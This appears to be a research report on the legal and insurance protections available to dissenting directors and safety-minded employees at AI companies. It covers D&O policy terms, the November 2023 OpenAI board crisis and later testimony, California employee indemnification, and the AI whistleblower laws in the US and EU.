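The conduct exclusion removes cover for fraud, crime and illegal personal gain. In Arch's form it applies only after a "final non-appealable adjudication" against the person, and it never applies to defence costs. A company therefore can't end cover for a dissenter's legal defence by accusing her of stealing secrets, and if she settles, the exclusion doesn't apply because there is no adjudication. Arch's form disregards findings from a lawsuit that the insurer brings to contest cover, but Guggenheim and Henderson (2008) warn in *D&O Liability Insurance* that some wordings let an insurer prove the dishonesty in such a lawsuit.

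Arch and Travelers exclude most claims for defamation and disparagement, while Nationwide advertises a policy with no express defamation exclusion. Even that policy might not help a director who criticises the company after leaving, because insurers generally cover only what people do in their role as directors.

#### Prior knowledge

When a company applies for this insurance, the insurer often asks on the application form whether anyone knows of facts that could lead to a claim. A dissenter is more likely than her colleagues to know of such facts, because she may have written a memo about them. If the company answers "no", the insurer may later refuse to cover her for a claim based on that memo.

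Under a severability clause, the insurer judges each person separately. In Arch's form, one person's knowledge "shall not be imputed to any other Insured Person", and the insurer cannot rescind the policy (cancel it retroactively). This protects a dissenter if the chief executive lied on the application, but her own knowledge can still count against her. She could ask the company to disclose her concern in the application or report it under the existing policy.

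Reporting a matter is also risky if the company changes insurers, because both forms exclude matters already reported under an earlier policy. Chubb's list includes an aerospace company whose main insurers refused to pay for that reason. A separate Side A policy contributed $6 million to the settlement.

### Side A difference-in-conditions policies

That aerospace company had bought an extra policy that sits above the main one and covers only individuals, so the company can't use up the limit on its own defence. Foley & Lardner's *D&O Insurance* explains that ordinary Side A cover applies when the company cannot indemnify someone because the law forbids it or the money has run out. Under a difference-in-conditions (DIC) policy, the insurer also "drops down" to pay some losses that the company or the main insurer should have paid.

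Coaction Specialty's *Coaction Collaborator Excess Side-A DIC Declarations* (2023) suits a dissenting director far better than the main policies. The insurer pays if the company "refuses, or is financially unable, to indemnify or advance", or if the company fails to pay for 45 days. The policy has no insured-versus-insured exclusion, and its conduct exclusion does not apply to independent directors, defined as those who have never worked for the company. A director who leaves while the policy is in force gets unlimited time to report claims about her earlier conduct, at no extra charge. The American insurer AIG also leaves the exclusion for company lawsuits out of its Side A policies.

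Collecting under drop-down cover can be harder than the policy wording suggests. The law firm Pillsbury (2017) calls triggering it "fraught with difficulties". A Chubb policy quoted by the insurance-law blog Policyholder Pulse pays only if the main insurer refuses in writing or fails to pay within 60 days of a written request. A director should therefore send a dated request to the company and every insurer as soon as the claim arrives.

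### Three disputes

#### The company sues its former director

On Arch's main form, the director would probably get nothing. The form makes an exception for defence costs that the company cannot pay because it is insolvent or the law prohibits it. But Delaware law allows a company to pay the defence costs of a director it is suing, so the exception does not apply when a solvent company chooses not to pay. AIG's main form has a wider exception for "non-indemnifiable loss", which might include the judgment, since Delaware law bars the company from reimbursing the director for it.

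A DIC policy can cover both legal fees and the judgment. Chubb's list of payouts includes the case of a solar energy company that sued its former directors over a large business deal. The main insurers refused to pay under the insured-versus-insured exclusion, and the DIC insurers funded a $50 million settlement. The case on the list closest to a whistleblower's involved a former officer of an insurance company, who told the official liquidating it that its parent planned to sell artworks belonging to the insurer. He then faced a claim that he had breached his duties by doing so. The main insurers again refused to pay, and a DIC insurer paid $1.15 million to settle.

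Suppose the former director, who has $150,000 in savings and legal bills of about $8,300 a month, is covered by a Coaction policy that her company bought. If everyone is slow to pay, the company ignores her for 45 days, the main insurer does the same, and Coaction takes the full 60 days that its policy allows for paying invoices. After five months she has spent about $42,000 and has $108,000 left. Coaction should then repay her, provided it consented to the costs, and cover the rest of the case. It would also pay the $500,000 judgment if she lost. Her expected cost therefore falls from $70,000 with advancement alone to roughly nothing, as long as the policy limit lasts.

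#### Investors sue the whole board

Directors' insurance works best when shareholders sue. The insured-versus-insured exclusion doesn't apply unless the investors had help from an insider whose assistance the policy doesn't exempt, and dissenters and loyalists have the same cover. In an ordinary investor lawsuit, the company usually pays the directors' costs and recovers them under Side B. The company generally can't fund the settlement of a derivative suit, so the directors need Side A for that. Chubb lists one such payout of $27 million, in a case where shareholders alleged that an energy company's directors breached their duties by removing its chief executive immediately after a merger. A dissenter's main risk in shareholder suits is that her colleagues will use up the shared limit.

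#### The company is insolvent or refuses to pay

If the company is insolvent, Side A pays, and the usual exceptions keep directors covered if a bankruptcy trustee sues them. PropertyCasualty360's *Not All A-Side Policies Are Equal* (2005) warns that a bankruptcy court may still freeze the main policy along with the company's assets. A separate Side A policy lowers that risk because the company has no claim on the money.

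If an outsider sues a director and the company is solvent but refuses to help, both Arch's main form and a DIC policy should cover the director. DIC insurers may pay even for an unpopular defendant. In one case, an investment bank's board voted not to indemnify a director accused of insider trading, and his first layer of Side A insurers refused to pay because of the conduct exclusion. According to Chubb, a DIC policy paid about $42 million for his defence, although he lost both the civil and the criminal cases.

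### Who decides what to buy

The company decides how much cover to buy and on what terms. This is a serious problem for a director who has left, because under claims-made cover the policy that applies is the one in force when the claim is made, and a hostile new board may have negotiated it. That board could accept a lower limit or a broader exclusion, or drop the DIC policy. Delaware's 2009 amendment protects indemnification rights from later repeal, but not insurance. If a contract obliges the company to maintain the cover and it doesn't, she has a claim against the company, but she may have to sue to enforce it. Coaction's unlimited reporting period is more useful, provided the company already has the policy on the day she leaves.

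Under Arch's form, directors have no cover for anything they do after the company merges into another or a buyer acquires more than half its voting shares. Their earlier conduct stays covered, but only for claims made before the policy expires. Run-off cover extends that deadline. In Coaction's specimen policy, it costs 125% of the annual premium for one year, 175% for three years and 225% for six, so a company paying $400,000 a year would pay $900,000 for six years of run-off cover. The buyer and seller usually agree who pays as part of the deal.

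When one faction of a board ousts another, nobody has bought the company, so these clauses generally don't apply. A departing director who wants the same protection has to negotiate for it in her exit agreement, and she may have little to offer in return.

### Exclusions for AI

Liability policies used to cover many AI losses because they did not mention AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" any trained model that can create content such as text, images or code (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Two narrower versions deal with particular kinds of claim (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

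All three apply to general liability insurance, which pays for harm to outsiders, so they don't affect directors' policies. They could affect a campaign group, because general liability policies normally cover defamation as part of "personal and advertising injury". If an AI company sued over a newsletter the group had drafted with a chatbot, the insurer might refuse to pay.

The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote an exclusion that does apply to directors. It removes cover for claims connected with "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", as quoted in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. It also applies to statements and disclosures about AI, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures* (2025). Those categories include most of what an AI developer's board deals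 with. A vote to release a model concerns deployment, a vote to stop a training run concerns development, and a warning to investors is a statement about AI. Directors whose policy has this exclusion would have almost no insurance for a safety dispute, whichever side they took.

The law firm Haynes Boone quotes a narrower exclusion from an actual policy, limited to use of generative AI "by the 'insured'". That limit would help a supermarket whose supplier used a chatbot, but it would do little for a company that builds chatbots and uses them in most of its work.

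It is less clear how many directors' policies contain such wording. State regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses from corporate policies by April 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the think tank CSIS. The report lists directors' insurance among the affected lines. But approval doesn't oblige insurers to use an exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. Brokers at Gallagher told Snape, in *Are AI exclusions in D&O becoming inevitable?*, that insurers had not yet added broad AI exclusions to directors' policies, but the brokers expected exclusions to come. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may also reduce cover less visibly, by revising definitions.

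Directors of an AI developer could therefore lose their cover, but they probably haven't yet. Insurers still compete hard for this business, and Haynes Boone points out that buyers can negotiate over exclusions. A DIC policy may also fill the gap. Coaction's DIC policy does not adopt the main policy's exclusions unless an amendment specifically adds them, so it could pay a claim that the main insurer had refused under an AI exclusion, although Coaction could add its own.

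Insurers exclude AI mainly because they have little claims history to set prices from, as PropertyCasualty360 (2026) reports, and because they fear that one fault could cause thousands of losses at once. Lyons gives the example of a miscalibrated inspection system that passes an entire run of defective products. CSIS adds that insurers often cannot see which models their customers use or how carefully they use them.

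The risk of simultaneous losses is a better reason to limit product cover than directors' cover, because a lawsuit over one board's vote to delay a model doesn't multiply across thousands of customers. But if a widely used model failed badly, shareholders could sue many boards at once. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said there had been very few claims so far and that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by placing cover, so he has an interest in keeping it broad.

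AI developers already struggle to buy enough insurance of other kinds. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though claims could run to billions. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered captive insurers, subsidiaries that a company sets up to insure itself. If a developer used a captive for its directors' policy, a dissenter it was suing would have to claim from the company's own subsidiary, so she would want an outside administrator to decide the claim.

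## The OpenAI board of November 2023 as a test

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and Helen Toner. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned as president the same day. The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. By Monday, nearly 670 of about 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated both men and resigned, according to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025). On Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. D'Angelo kept his seat, while McCauley, Sutskever and Toner left the board.

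### Threats of legal action

Toner described the legal pressure in a newspaper interview that December. According to *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023), an OpenAI lawyer told her that Altman's dismissal might bring the company down, and that she would breach her fiduciary duties (care and loyalty) unless she resigned immediately. Toner called this an intimidation tactic. She is the only source for the conversation, and Robison does not name the lawyer.

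Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states follow closely, an organisation's lawyer represents the organisation, not its directors personally, and must make that clear to a director whose interests conflict with the organisation's. Toner would therefore have needed advice from her own lawyer during a weekend crisis about whether the warning was sound.

Some investors were also working with legal advisers on a possible case against the board, according to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2023). *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023) cites a source who said several venture capital firms would probably share the cost, although it was unclear what they would allege.

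Two law professors told Reuters that the investors were badly placed to sue. Minor Myers pointed out that OpenAI's structure left nobody in the usual position of an injured shareholder. Paul Weitzel said that investors would have a "weak case" even if they found a way to sue, because the law gives boards wide latitude over business decisions, including ones that backfire. He added that OpenAI ran its business through a limited liability company, which might further protect the nonprofit's directors. Delaware law lets the owners of such a company reduce or remove fiduciary duties by contract.

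Even a weak case would have been expensive to defend. But both reports describe the situation on Monday 20 November, when investors feared that Altman and most of the staff would go to Microsoft. Altman's return removed most of the loss investors could have sued over.

### Was the OpenAI lawyer right?

The four directors sat on the board of a charity, OpenAI, Inc., which controlled the business. Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) explain in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* that the directors owed their duties to the charity, in light of its charitable purposes. Damage to the business was therefore a breach of those duties only if the directors had also failed the charity.

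OpenAI's published charter, a statement of principles, says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". That sentence probably had little legal force by itself, since humanity cannot sue. The binding document is the charity's certificate of incorporation, which sets the narrower purpose of researching, developing and distributing AI technology that benefits the public. Investors had also accepted in writing that the mission came first. According to Aprill and her co-authors, the investment documents warned that the company might never make a profit and suggested viewing an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

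The law firm Foley & Lardner was less sure that this protected the directors. It doubted that the duty of loyalty let them serve "all of humanity" to the exclusion of investors and employees. Still, it saw no sign that any director stood to gain personally at OpenAI's expense, which is what most loyalty claims allege. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, are much harsher about the board. They argue that it endangered investors and set back its own mission, partly because safety-minded researchers later left to start potential competitors. But even they accept that the directors' duties allowed the board to put the mission before profit.

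The lawyer's warning is more persuasive if it was about the mission. If the staff had left for Microsoft, they would have taken their expertise to an ordinary for-profit company, and the charity would have lost most of its influence over advanced AI. Toner replied that even OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever later testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no. A court would be unlikely to find either view disloyal if the director honestly held it.

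The duty of care was a bigger problem. Foley & Lardner list the surprise dismissal, Brockman's exclusion from the discussions, two interim chief executives in quick succession and an apparent disregard for a pending employee share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Sutskever's testimony would also help a plaintiff. He had written the independent directors a 52-page memo on Altman, and most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He did not check her claims with the other people involved ("It didn't occur to me"), and he called the process "rushed" and the board inexperienced.

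That is poor preparation, but Delaware judges normally require gross negligence, which is close to reckless indifference, before they find a breach of the duty of care. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on information from the company's officers, such as Murati. If the charity's certificate still had no exculpation clause, as in 2015, a claim for damages could have survived long enough to be expensive, though it would probably have failed.

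The demand that Toner resign was the least convincing part of the warning. A director who concludes that a vote was a mistake can vote to reverse it. Neither duty requires her to resign because an executive's supporters have threatened to leave.

### The WilmerHale review and the terms of departure

In December 2023, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, but not the report itself.

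According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the old board had "acted within its broad discretion", that its public statement accurately described its reasons, and that it had not expected to destabilise the company. But the firm also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, notice to important stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond. It concluded that the cause was a loss of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner had said much the same about the cause. Daily Journal reports that Altman told the jury in 2026 that he doubted the board's stated reason was the full one.

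The new chairman, Bret Taylor, made the remark most useful to the former directors' legal position. He told reporters that the review had "concluded the board acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). Good faith is a central part of Delaware's test for indemnification, so OpenAI would have found it awkward to refuse payment later by alleging that the directors had not acted in good faith. But Taylor's remark did not bind investors or a court, and the review's published summary does not use the phrase.

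Neither OpenAI's announcement of Altman's return nor the summary says whether the departing directors received a release or an indemnity. In a release, the company gives up its own claims against a director. A release would have covered the breach the lawyer alleged, but not a lawsuit by investors or an attorney general. For that, the directors would have needed a promise of indemnification.

They were well placed to ask for both. Under OpenAI's 2016 bylaws, only the directors could elect new directors, so if that rule was still in force, Altman's supporters needed their votes to install a new board. Few dissenting directors have that much leverage when they leave. D'Angelo stayed on the board, which may also have protected the others, because a board that sued them over the dismissal would have been challenging a vote that one of its own members had cast.

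### Testimony in 2025 and 2026

The directors' best-documented legal burden came later, from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman's dismissal became evidence in the case, and McCauley, Sutskever and Toner all gave depositions, though they were not defendants.

Sutskever's deposition took place in San Francisco on 1 October 2025 and ran past eight in the evening. Four lawyers from the law firm Cooley represented him. On their instructions, he refused to say what his OpenAI shares were worth, and Musk's side later asked the court to begin contempt proceedings. Judge Thomas Hixson declined, but told Sutskever to finish his deposition and hand over a second memo, about Brockman, by 5 November unless a higher judge paused the order. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever pushes back against Musk in OpenAI lawsuit* reports that his lawyers responded with filings arguing that the demands invaded his financial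 privacy and went beyond what the two sides had agreed.

Sutskever testified in person at the trial in May 2026. On 6 May, jurors watched Toner's recorded deposition, in which she said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026)). The next day they watched McCauley's, in which she said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra.

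Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, used Sutskever's deposition to probe the former directors' competence and motives. She asked him where Toner and McCauley lived, whether they were experts in AI safety, and about Toner's links to people connected with Anthropic. Sutskever also testified that the board had briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, and that the other directors were "a lot more supportive" of the idea than he was. A plaintiff suing the directors could have used that testimony to allege that they wanted to help a competitor, although considering a merger is an ordinary part of a board's work.

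A witness can run up a large bill too. Suppose two lawyers each charge $1,000 an hour, spend 40 hours preparing a former director and sit through an eight-hour day with her. (These figures are invented.) The deposition costs:

$$2 \times (40 + 8) \times \$1{,}000 = \$96{,}000$$

A dissenter with $150,000 in savings would have $54,000 left, and a dispute over documents or a second session would reduce that further. Federal law entitles her to a witness fee of $40 a day, plus travel. Delaware's compulsory reimbursement would not help, because it depends on winning a case and a witness has none to win. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws covered witnesses only at the company's discretion.

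A director who was sued would have further costs, probably including fees for an expert witness on the duties of nonprofit boards. Musk's side hired David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, who told the jury that a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. The four directors would have wanted the same testimony. Piedmont Exedra reports that Schizer charged $1,500 an hour and estimated his fees so far at $300,000 to $375,000.

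### Who was paying Sutskever's lawyers?

Near the end of Sutskever's deposition, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked who was paying Sutskever's legal fees. Sutskever's lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, told him not to answer, then withdrew the objection. Sutskever said he was not sure. He had received no bills, and when Molo asked whether OpenAI was paying, he said that was "probably the case", because "I don't know who else it would be". He also said that nobody at OpenAI had told him to hire these lawyers, and he recalled that his then girlfriend had found Agnolucci.

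Sutskever's testimony establishes that he had seen no bills and believed OpenAI was paying. It does not establish whether OpenAI was in fact paying or, if so, whether a bylaw or contract required it to or it did so out of goodwill. An insurer could also have been covering some of the cost. The testimony also doesn't show who paid for Toner and McCauley. Sutskever had changed sides during the crisis, signed the employees' letter and stayed at OpenAI until May 2024, so the company may have treated him more generously than it treated them.

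#### Why companies pay, and the risk of divided loyalty

Companies often pay for a former director's lawyers, because the director became a witness through work for the company and few people would join a board if they had to pay their own lawyers through years of testimony. The company also benefits, because a well-prepared witness is less likely to make a damaging mistake or disclose confidential legal advice. A separate law firm is sensible when the witness's interests may differ from the company's, as Sutskever's plainly could.

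But a lawyer may be reluctant to upset whoever pays the bills. A firm that hopes for more work from AI companies might advise a witness to volunteer as little as possible, or discourage her from settling on terms that would embarrass the company. The client might never notice, because the advice would look like ordinary caution.

Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may accept payment from someone other than the client only if the client gives informed consent, the payer does not interfere with the lawyer's independent judgment, and the client's information stays confidential. California generally requires that consent to be in writing. If OpenAI was paying, Sutskever should normally have agreed to it in writing, so his uncertainty is a little odd. He may have signed a form and forgotten it, since he could not recall many other things that day, or an exception may have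 applied.

Agnolucci did not behave as though OpenAI controlled her. She objected repeatedly to questions from OpenAI's lawyer, Eddy, as well as to Molo's, and at one point told Eddy that she was "bordering on harassing the witness". That is reassuring, but a transcript can't show what advice a client received beforehand.

The rules also do little to make a company pay on time. A dissenter can reduce the risk of divided loyalty by paying a second lawyer for a few hours of advice. Sutskever, with a stake worth billions, could have removed that risk by paying for his whole defence, but Toner and McCauley may not have been able to afford that.

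### Would better cover have changed the outcome?

The threat of liability probably didn't drive Toner, the only director known to have received it, off the board. By her account, she didn't resign when the lawyer told her to. She left as part of the deal that brought Altman back, after almost the whole staff had threatened to quit.

Indemnification and insurance could not have replaced several hundred engineers, or Microsoft's computing power. The employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because the crisis had put the sale of their shares at risk. Sutskever testified that executives told the directors OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned. He had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way", and he said he was not worried about losing his own shares. Better legal protection would not have corrected his misjudgment of the employees, and he apparently didn't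 need it to overcome any concern about his shares.

Money for advice before the vote might have helped more. Foley & Lardner argue that experienced lawyers and communications advisers could have warned the board how staff and investors would react, and note that Delaware courts look favourably on boards that consult such advisers. The board had some advisers, since WilmerHale interviewed them, but the summary doesn't give the date they started work. A longer inquiry would also have been harder to keep secret. Sutskever testified that he didn't send his memo to Altman because he feared Altman would "find a way to make [the directors' discussions] disappear".

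Cover would have mattered much more if the directors had refused to give way and OpenAI had then collapsed. Investors would have had large losses to sue over, and the directors would probably have had to rely on Side A insurance.

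## Employees: employer-paid defence and fee awards under whistleblower laws

Few researchers at AI companies have the kind of indemnification contract a director can negotiate, so they depend mostly on ordinary employment law and whistleblower laws. California employment law makes employers pay for some lawsuits against their staff, and whistleblower laws can make an employer pay if it punishes someone for speaking up.

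### What a California employer must pay

Section 2802 of California's Labor Code requires an employer to cover an employee's "necessary expenditures or losses", including legal costs, when they result directly from doing the job. If a researcher publishes an evaluation of a rival's model as part of her work and the rival sues her for defamation, her employer must pay for her defence and for any settlement or judgment. She doesn't need to be an officer, and she can't sign the right away, because section 2804 voids any waiver. If the employer refuses to pay, she can also recover the cost of enforcing this right.

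The employer can often choose the lawyer, though. In *Carter v. Entercom* (2013), a radio presenter sued over a fatal on-air contest turned down the lawyer his employer's insurer offered and hired his own. A California appeals court held that the employer didn't have to repay him, because the expense wasn't necessary. A dissenter who distrusts her employer's lawyer would need to show a real conflict of interest before she could expect the employer to pay for another one. Section 2802 also sets no timetable for paying legal bills during a case, so an employee may have to pay them herself and recover the money later, with interest from the date she paid.

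*Nicholas Laboratories v. Chen* (2011) sets the biggest limit for a dissenter. Chen successfully defended a lawsuit by his former employer, then asked it to pay his legal fees under section 2802. The appeals court refused because it read the duty to indemnify as covering claims by outsiders. It did not think the legislature had meant to override the American rule, under which each side pays its own legal fees, in disputes between an employer and an employee. The employer therefore has to pay for the researcher's defence if a rival sues her over her evaluation, but not if the employer itself sues her for leaking it, even if she wins.

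Her employment contract might help. Some contracts let the company recover its legal fees if it wins a dispute over the contract. Section 1717 of California's Civil Code makes such a clause apply to both sides, so an employee who defeats the company's contract claim can recover her fees from it. But if the company voluntarily drops the claim, neither side counts as the winner under section 1717, so a company that expects to lose can withdraw and leave her to pay her own fees.

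### The programmer who was a vice president

If a company promises to indemnify its officers, an employee might try to show that she is one. Sergey Aleynikov, who wrote high-frequency trading software at a Goldman Sachs subsidiary, had the title of vice president. In 2009 he copied some of the source code before leaving for a start-up. A federal jury convicted him in 2010, and an appeals court threw out the conviction in 2012, after he had spent about a year in prison. New York prosecutors then charged him under state law over the same code.

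Aleynikov asked the parent company, Goldman Sachs Group, to repay the cost of his federal defence and advance the cost of the state one. Its bylaws promised both to officers of its subsidiaries. A federal judge in New Jersey ordered advancement in 2013, but an appeals court reversed the order by two votes to one in *Aleynikov v. Goldman Sachs* (2014). Aleynikov was one of thousands of vice presidents at Goldman, and the majority thought the title might show only seniority, not that he was an officer. Courts usually read an unclear bylaw against the company that wrote it, but the majority declined to because the dispute was over whether the bylaw gave Aleynikov any rights at all.

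The case moved to Delaware's Court of Chancery, which held a trial and ruled against Aleynikov in 2016. The judge, Travis Laster, indicated that he would have read the bylaw in Aleynikov's favour if the federal decision had not bound him. By then, the state criminal trial that Aleynikov wanted Goldman to pay for had finished.

AI companies' technical staff are probably in a weaker position than he was. OpenAI and Anthropic give many of their researchers and engineers the title "member of technical staff", which sounds much less like an officer than "vice president". Someone who runs a safety team and has a senior title would have a better argument, but testing it might take years and a great deal of money. Section 145 of Delaware's corporation law allows a company to cover ordinary employees, so a researcher in a sensitive job can ask for a contract that names her. If the company prefers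 to rely on its bylaws, she should check whether they define "officer", perhaps as someone the board has formally appointed.

### Whistleblower laws as a way to fund a case

A typical whistleblower law lets a worker sue an employer that dismissed, demoted or otherwise punished her for making a protected report. Many of these laws have a one-way fee award, which means the employer pays her lawyers if she wins but she doesn't pay the employer's if she loses, though New York makes an exception for baseless claims. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, warns that staff who lose their jobs after raising concerns about AI may sue under the general retaliation laws of California and New York.

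A dismissed worker has to pay for her lawsuit while looking for a new job. Suppose the dissenter with $150,000 in savings brings a retaliation case that costs $200,000 over two years, and her living costs exceed her income by $5,000 a month (an invented figure). She draws about $13,300 a month from her savings, which run out in the twelfth month. A fee award at the end of the second year would cover her legal fees in full, but it would arrive about a year after her savings ran out.

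#### Lawyers who wait for their money

The prospect of a fee award can persuade a lawyer to take the case without charging her as it goes along. It may not be enough by itself. If a lawyer expects to do $200,000 of work and sees a 50% chance of winning, a fee award of $200,000 is worth only $100,000 to them on average. They also need a share of the worker's damages. Suppose she would win $600,000, and her agreement gives the lawyer a third of that as well as the fee award. The lawyer's average income from cases like hers would be:

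$$0.5 \times \left(\$200{,}000 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times \$600{,}000\right) = \$200{,}000$$

That only just pays for the work. The lawyer would probably refuse if the odds were worse or if the worker had found a good new job quickly, since damages depend largely on lost pay. California judges can increase a fee award to compensate a lawyer for the risk of earning nothing, but the US Supreme Court has ruled this out under ordinary federal fee laws.

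A fee award also covers only the claims the worker brings. If the company sues her for breach of contract, she can counterclaim that the lawsuit is retaliation, but she still has to pay for her defence against the original claim. Contingency lawyers rarely take on that kind of defence.

#### Rewards

Some government programmes pay people for information. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) reports that the SEC awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people between 2012 and mid-2025. That averages about $5 million per person, enough to attract good lawyers on contingency. But awards fell steeply in the SEC's 2025 financial year, to only $60 million, according to Debevoise.

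A safety researcher would have to connect her concern to fraud against investors. She might do so if a company told shareholders that a model had passed tests it had failed. If the company was honest about a dangerous model, there would be no penalty for the SEC to share with her. Even a successful whistleblower has to wait until the agency has investigated, imposed a penalty and collected it.

Congress is considering a similar reward programme for reports about illegal exports of AI chips, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026). It would not help someone worried about what a model might do.

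### What the AI whistleblower laws cover

The United States has no general whistleblower statute for private companies. Protection depends on the employer, the subject of the report and who receives it. Lawmakers in California, Washington and Brussels have each tried to fill some of the gap for AI.

| Law or proposal | Who it protects | A danger that breaks no law | Legal fees for a worker who wins | Status |
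|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety staff at developers of the largest models | Covered if catastrophic | A court may award them | In force since January 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Covered if "substantial and specific" | The employer pays | Before Congress in August 2026 |
| Amendment to the 2026 defence bill (federal) | Employees and contractors | Covered on nearly identical terms | Nearly identical terms | Introduced in June 2026 |
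| EU Whistleblower Directive, for breaches of the AI Act | Workers, contractors, shareholders and board members | Covered only if it involves a breach of EU law | Depends on the member state | Due to apply from 2 August 2026 |

#### California

SB 53 bars retaliation against employees whose work is "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. It may therefore not protect an engineer who works on a model's speed and notices something alarming. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill reduced the number of people it protects.

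The danger also has to be very large. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The employee can report it to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to act on it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and update the employee monthly on what they have done about her report, as Cleary Gottlieb explains.

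SB 53 lets a court award legal fees to an employee who wins, but is less clear about what else she would get. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), two lawyers who represent whistleblowers point out that, unlike other California whistleblower laws, SB 53 does not expressly let her recover lost income or compensation for distress. That is a serious flaw if she needs a contingency lawyer, because without damages the lawyer in the calculation above would earn an average of $100,000 for $200,000 of work. A sensible lawyer would add a claim under another California law that provides damages.

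In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI laws. An order can't repeal a state statute, and SB 53 took effect on schedule the following month.

#### Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with three Republican and three Democratic colleagues. It would protect workers who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, or security lapses that could let someone steal the technology. Bullock and Arnold, who support the bill, consider the danger provision its most important part because California's main whistleblower statute covers only violations of law. A worker who won her case could get her job back, along with back pay, damages and legal fees.

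The bill would also stop companies from using contracts to take these rights away. It would not protect disclosures to journalists or campaign groups. Bullock and Arnold defend that limit as a way to stop disgruntled employees from handing technical secrets to competitors, but concede that it excludes the media "for better or worse". They also expect that the bill would not protect reports about highly speculative future harms, which could be a problem for people whose main worry is a system that doesn't exist yet.

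In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, call the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They say it adds contractors, although Cleary Gottlieb describes the original bill as already covering independent contractors.

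The Great American AI Act would put whistleblower protections inside a much broader law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it on 4 June 2026 as a 269-page discussion draft to get comments from companies, researchers and the public before introducing a bill (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). Sayidali and colleagues praise its whistleblower provisions, but less warmly than they praise Grassley's.

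The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Depending on the final wording, federal whistleblower protections could replace those a California safety researcher has under SB 53. If Congress dropped the draft's whistleblower provisions but kept the override, the researcher could be left with neither.

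That second possibility is plausible. On 23 July, Obernolte and several colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) describes it as drawn from the larger draft. The sponsors' summary focuses on audits, incident reports, risk assessments and avoiding a patchwork of state rules, as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In late August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve the whistleblower proposals before passing any of them.

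#### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive sets minimum rules that each member state writes into its own law. In November 2025, the European Commission opened an online tool for anonymously reporting breaches of the AI Act to its AI Office. Early users took a risk, because the directive's protection against retaliation was not due to cover AI Act breaches until 2 August 2026. Before then, as Cleary Gottlieb explains, it applied only if a report also concerned a subject such as product safety or privacy.

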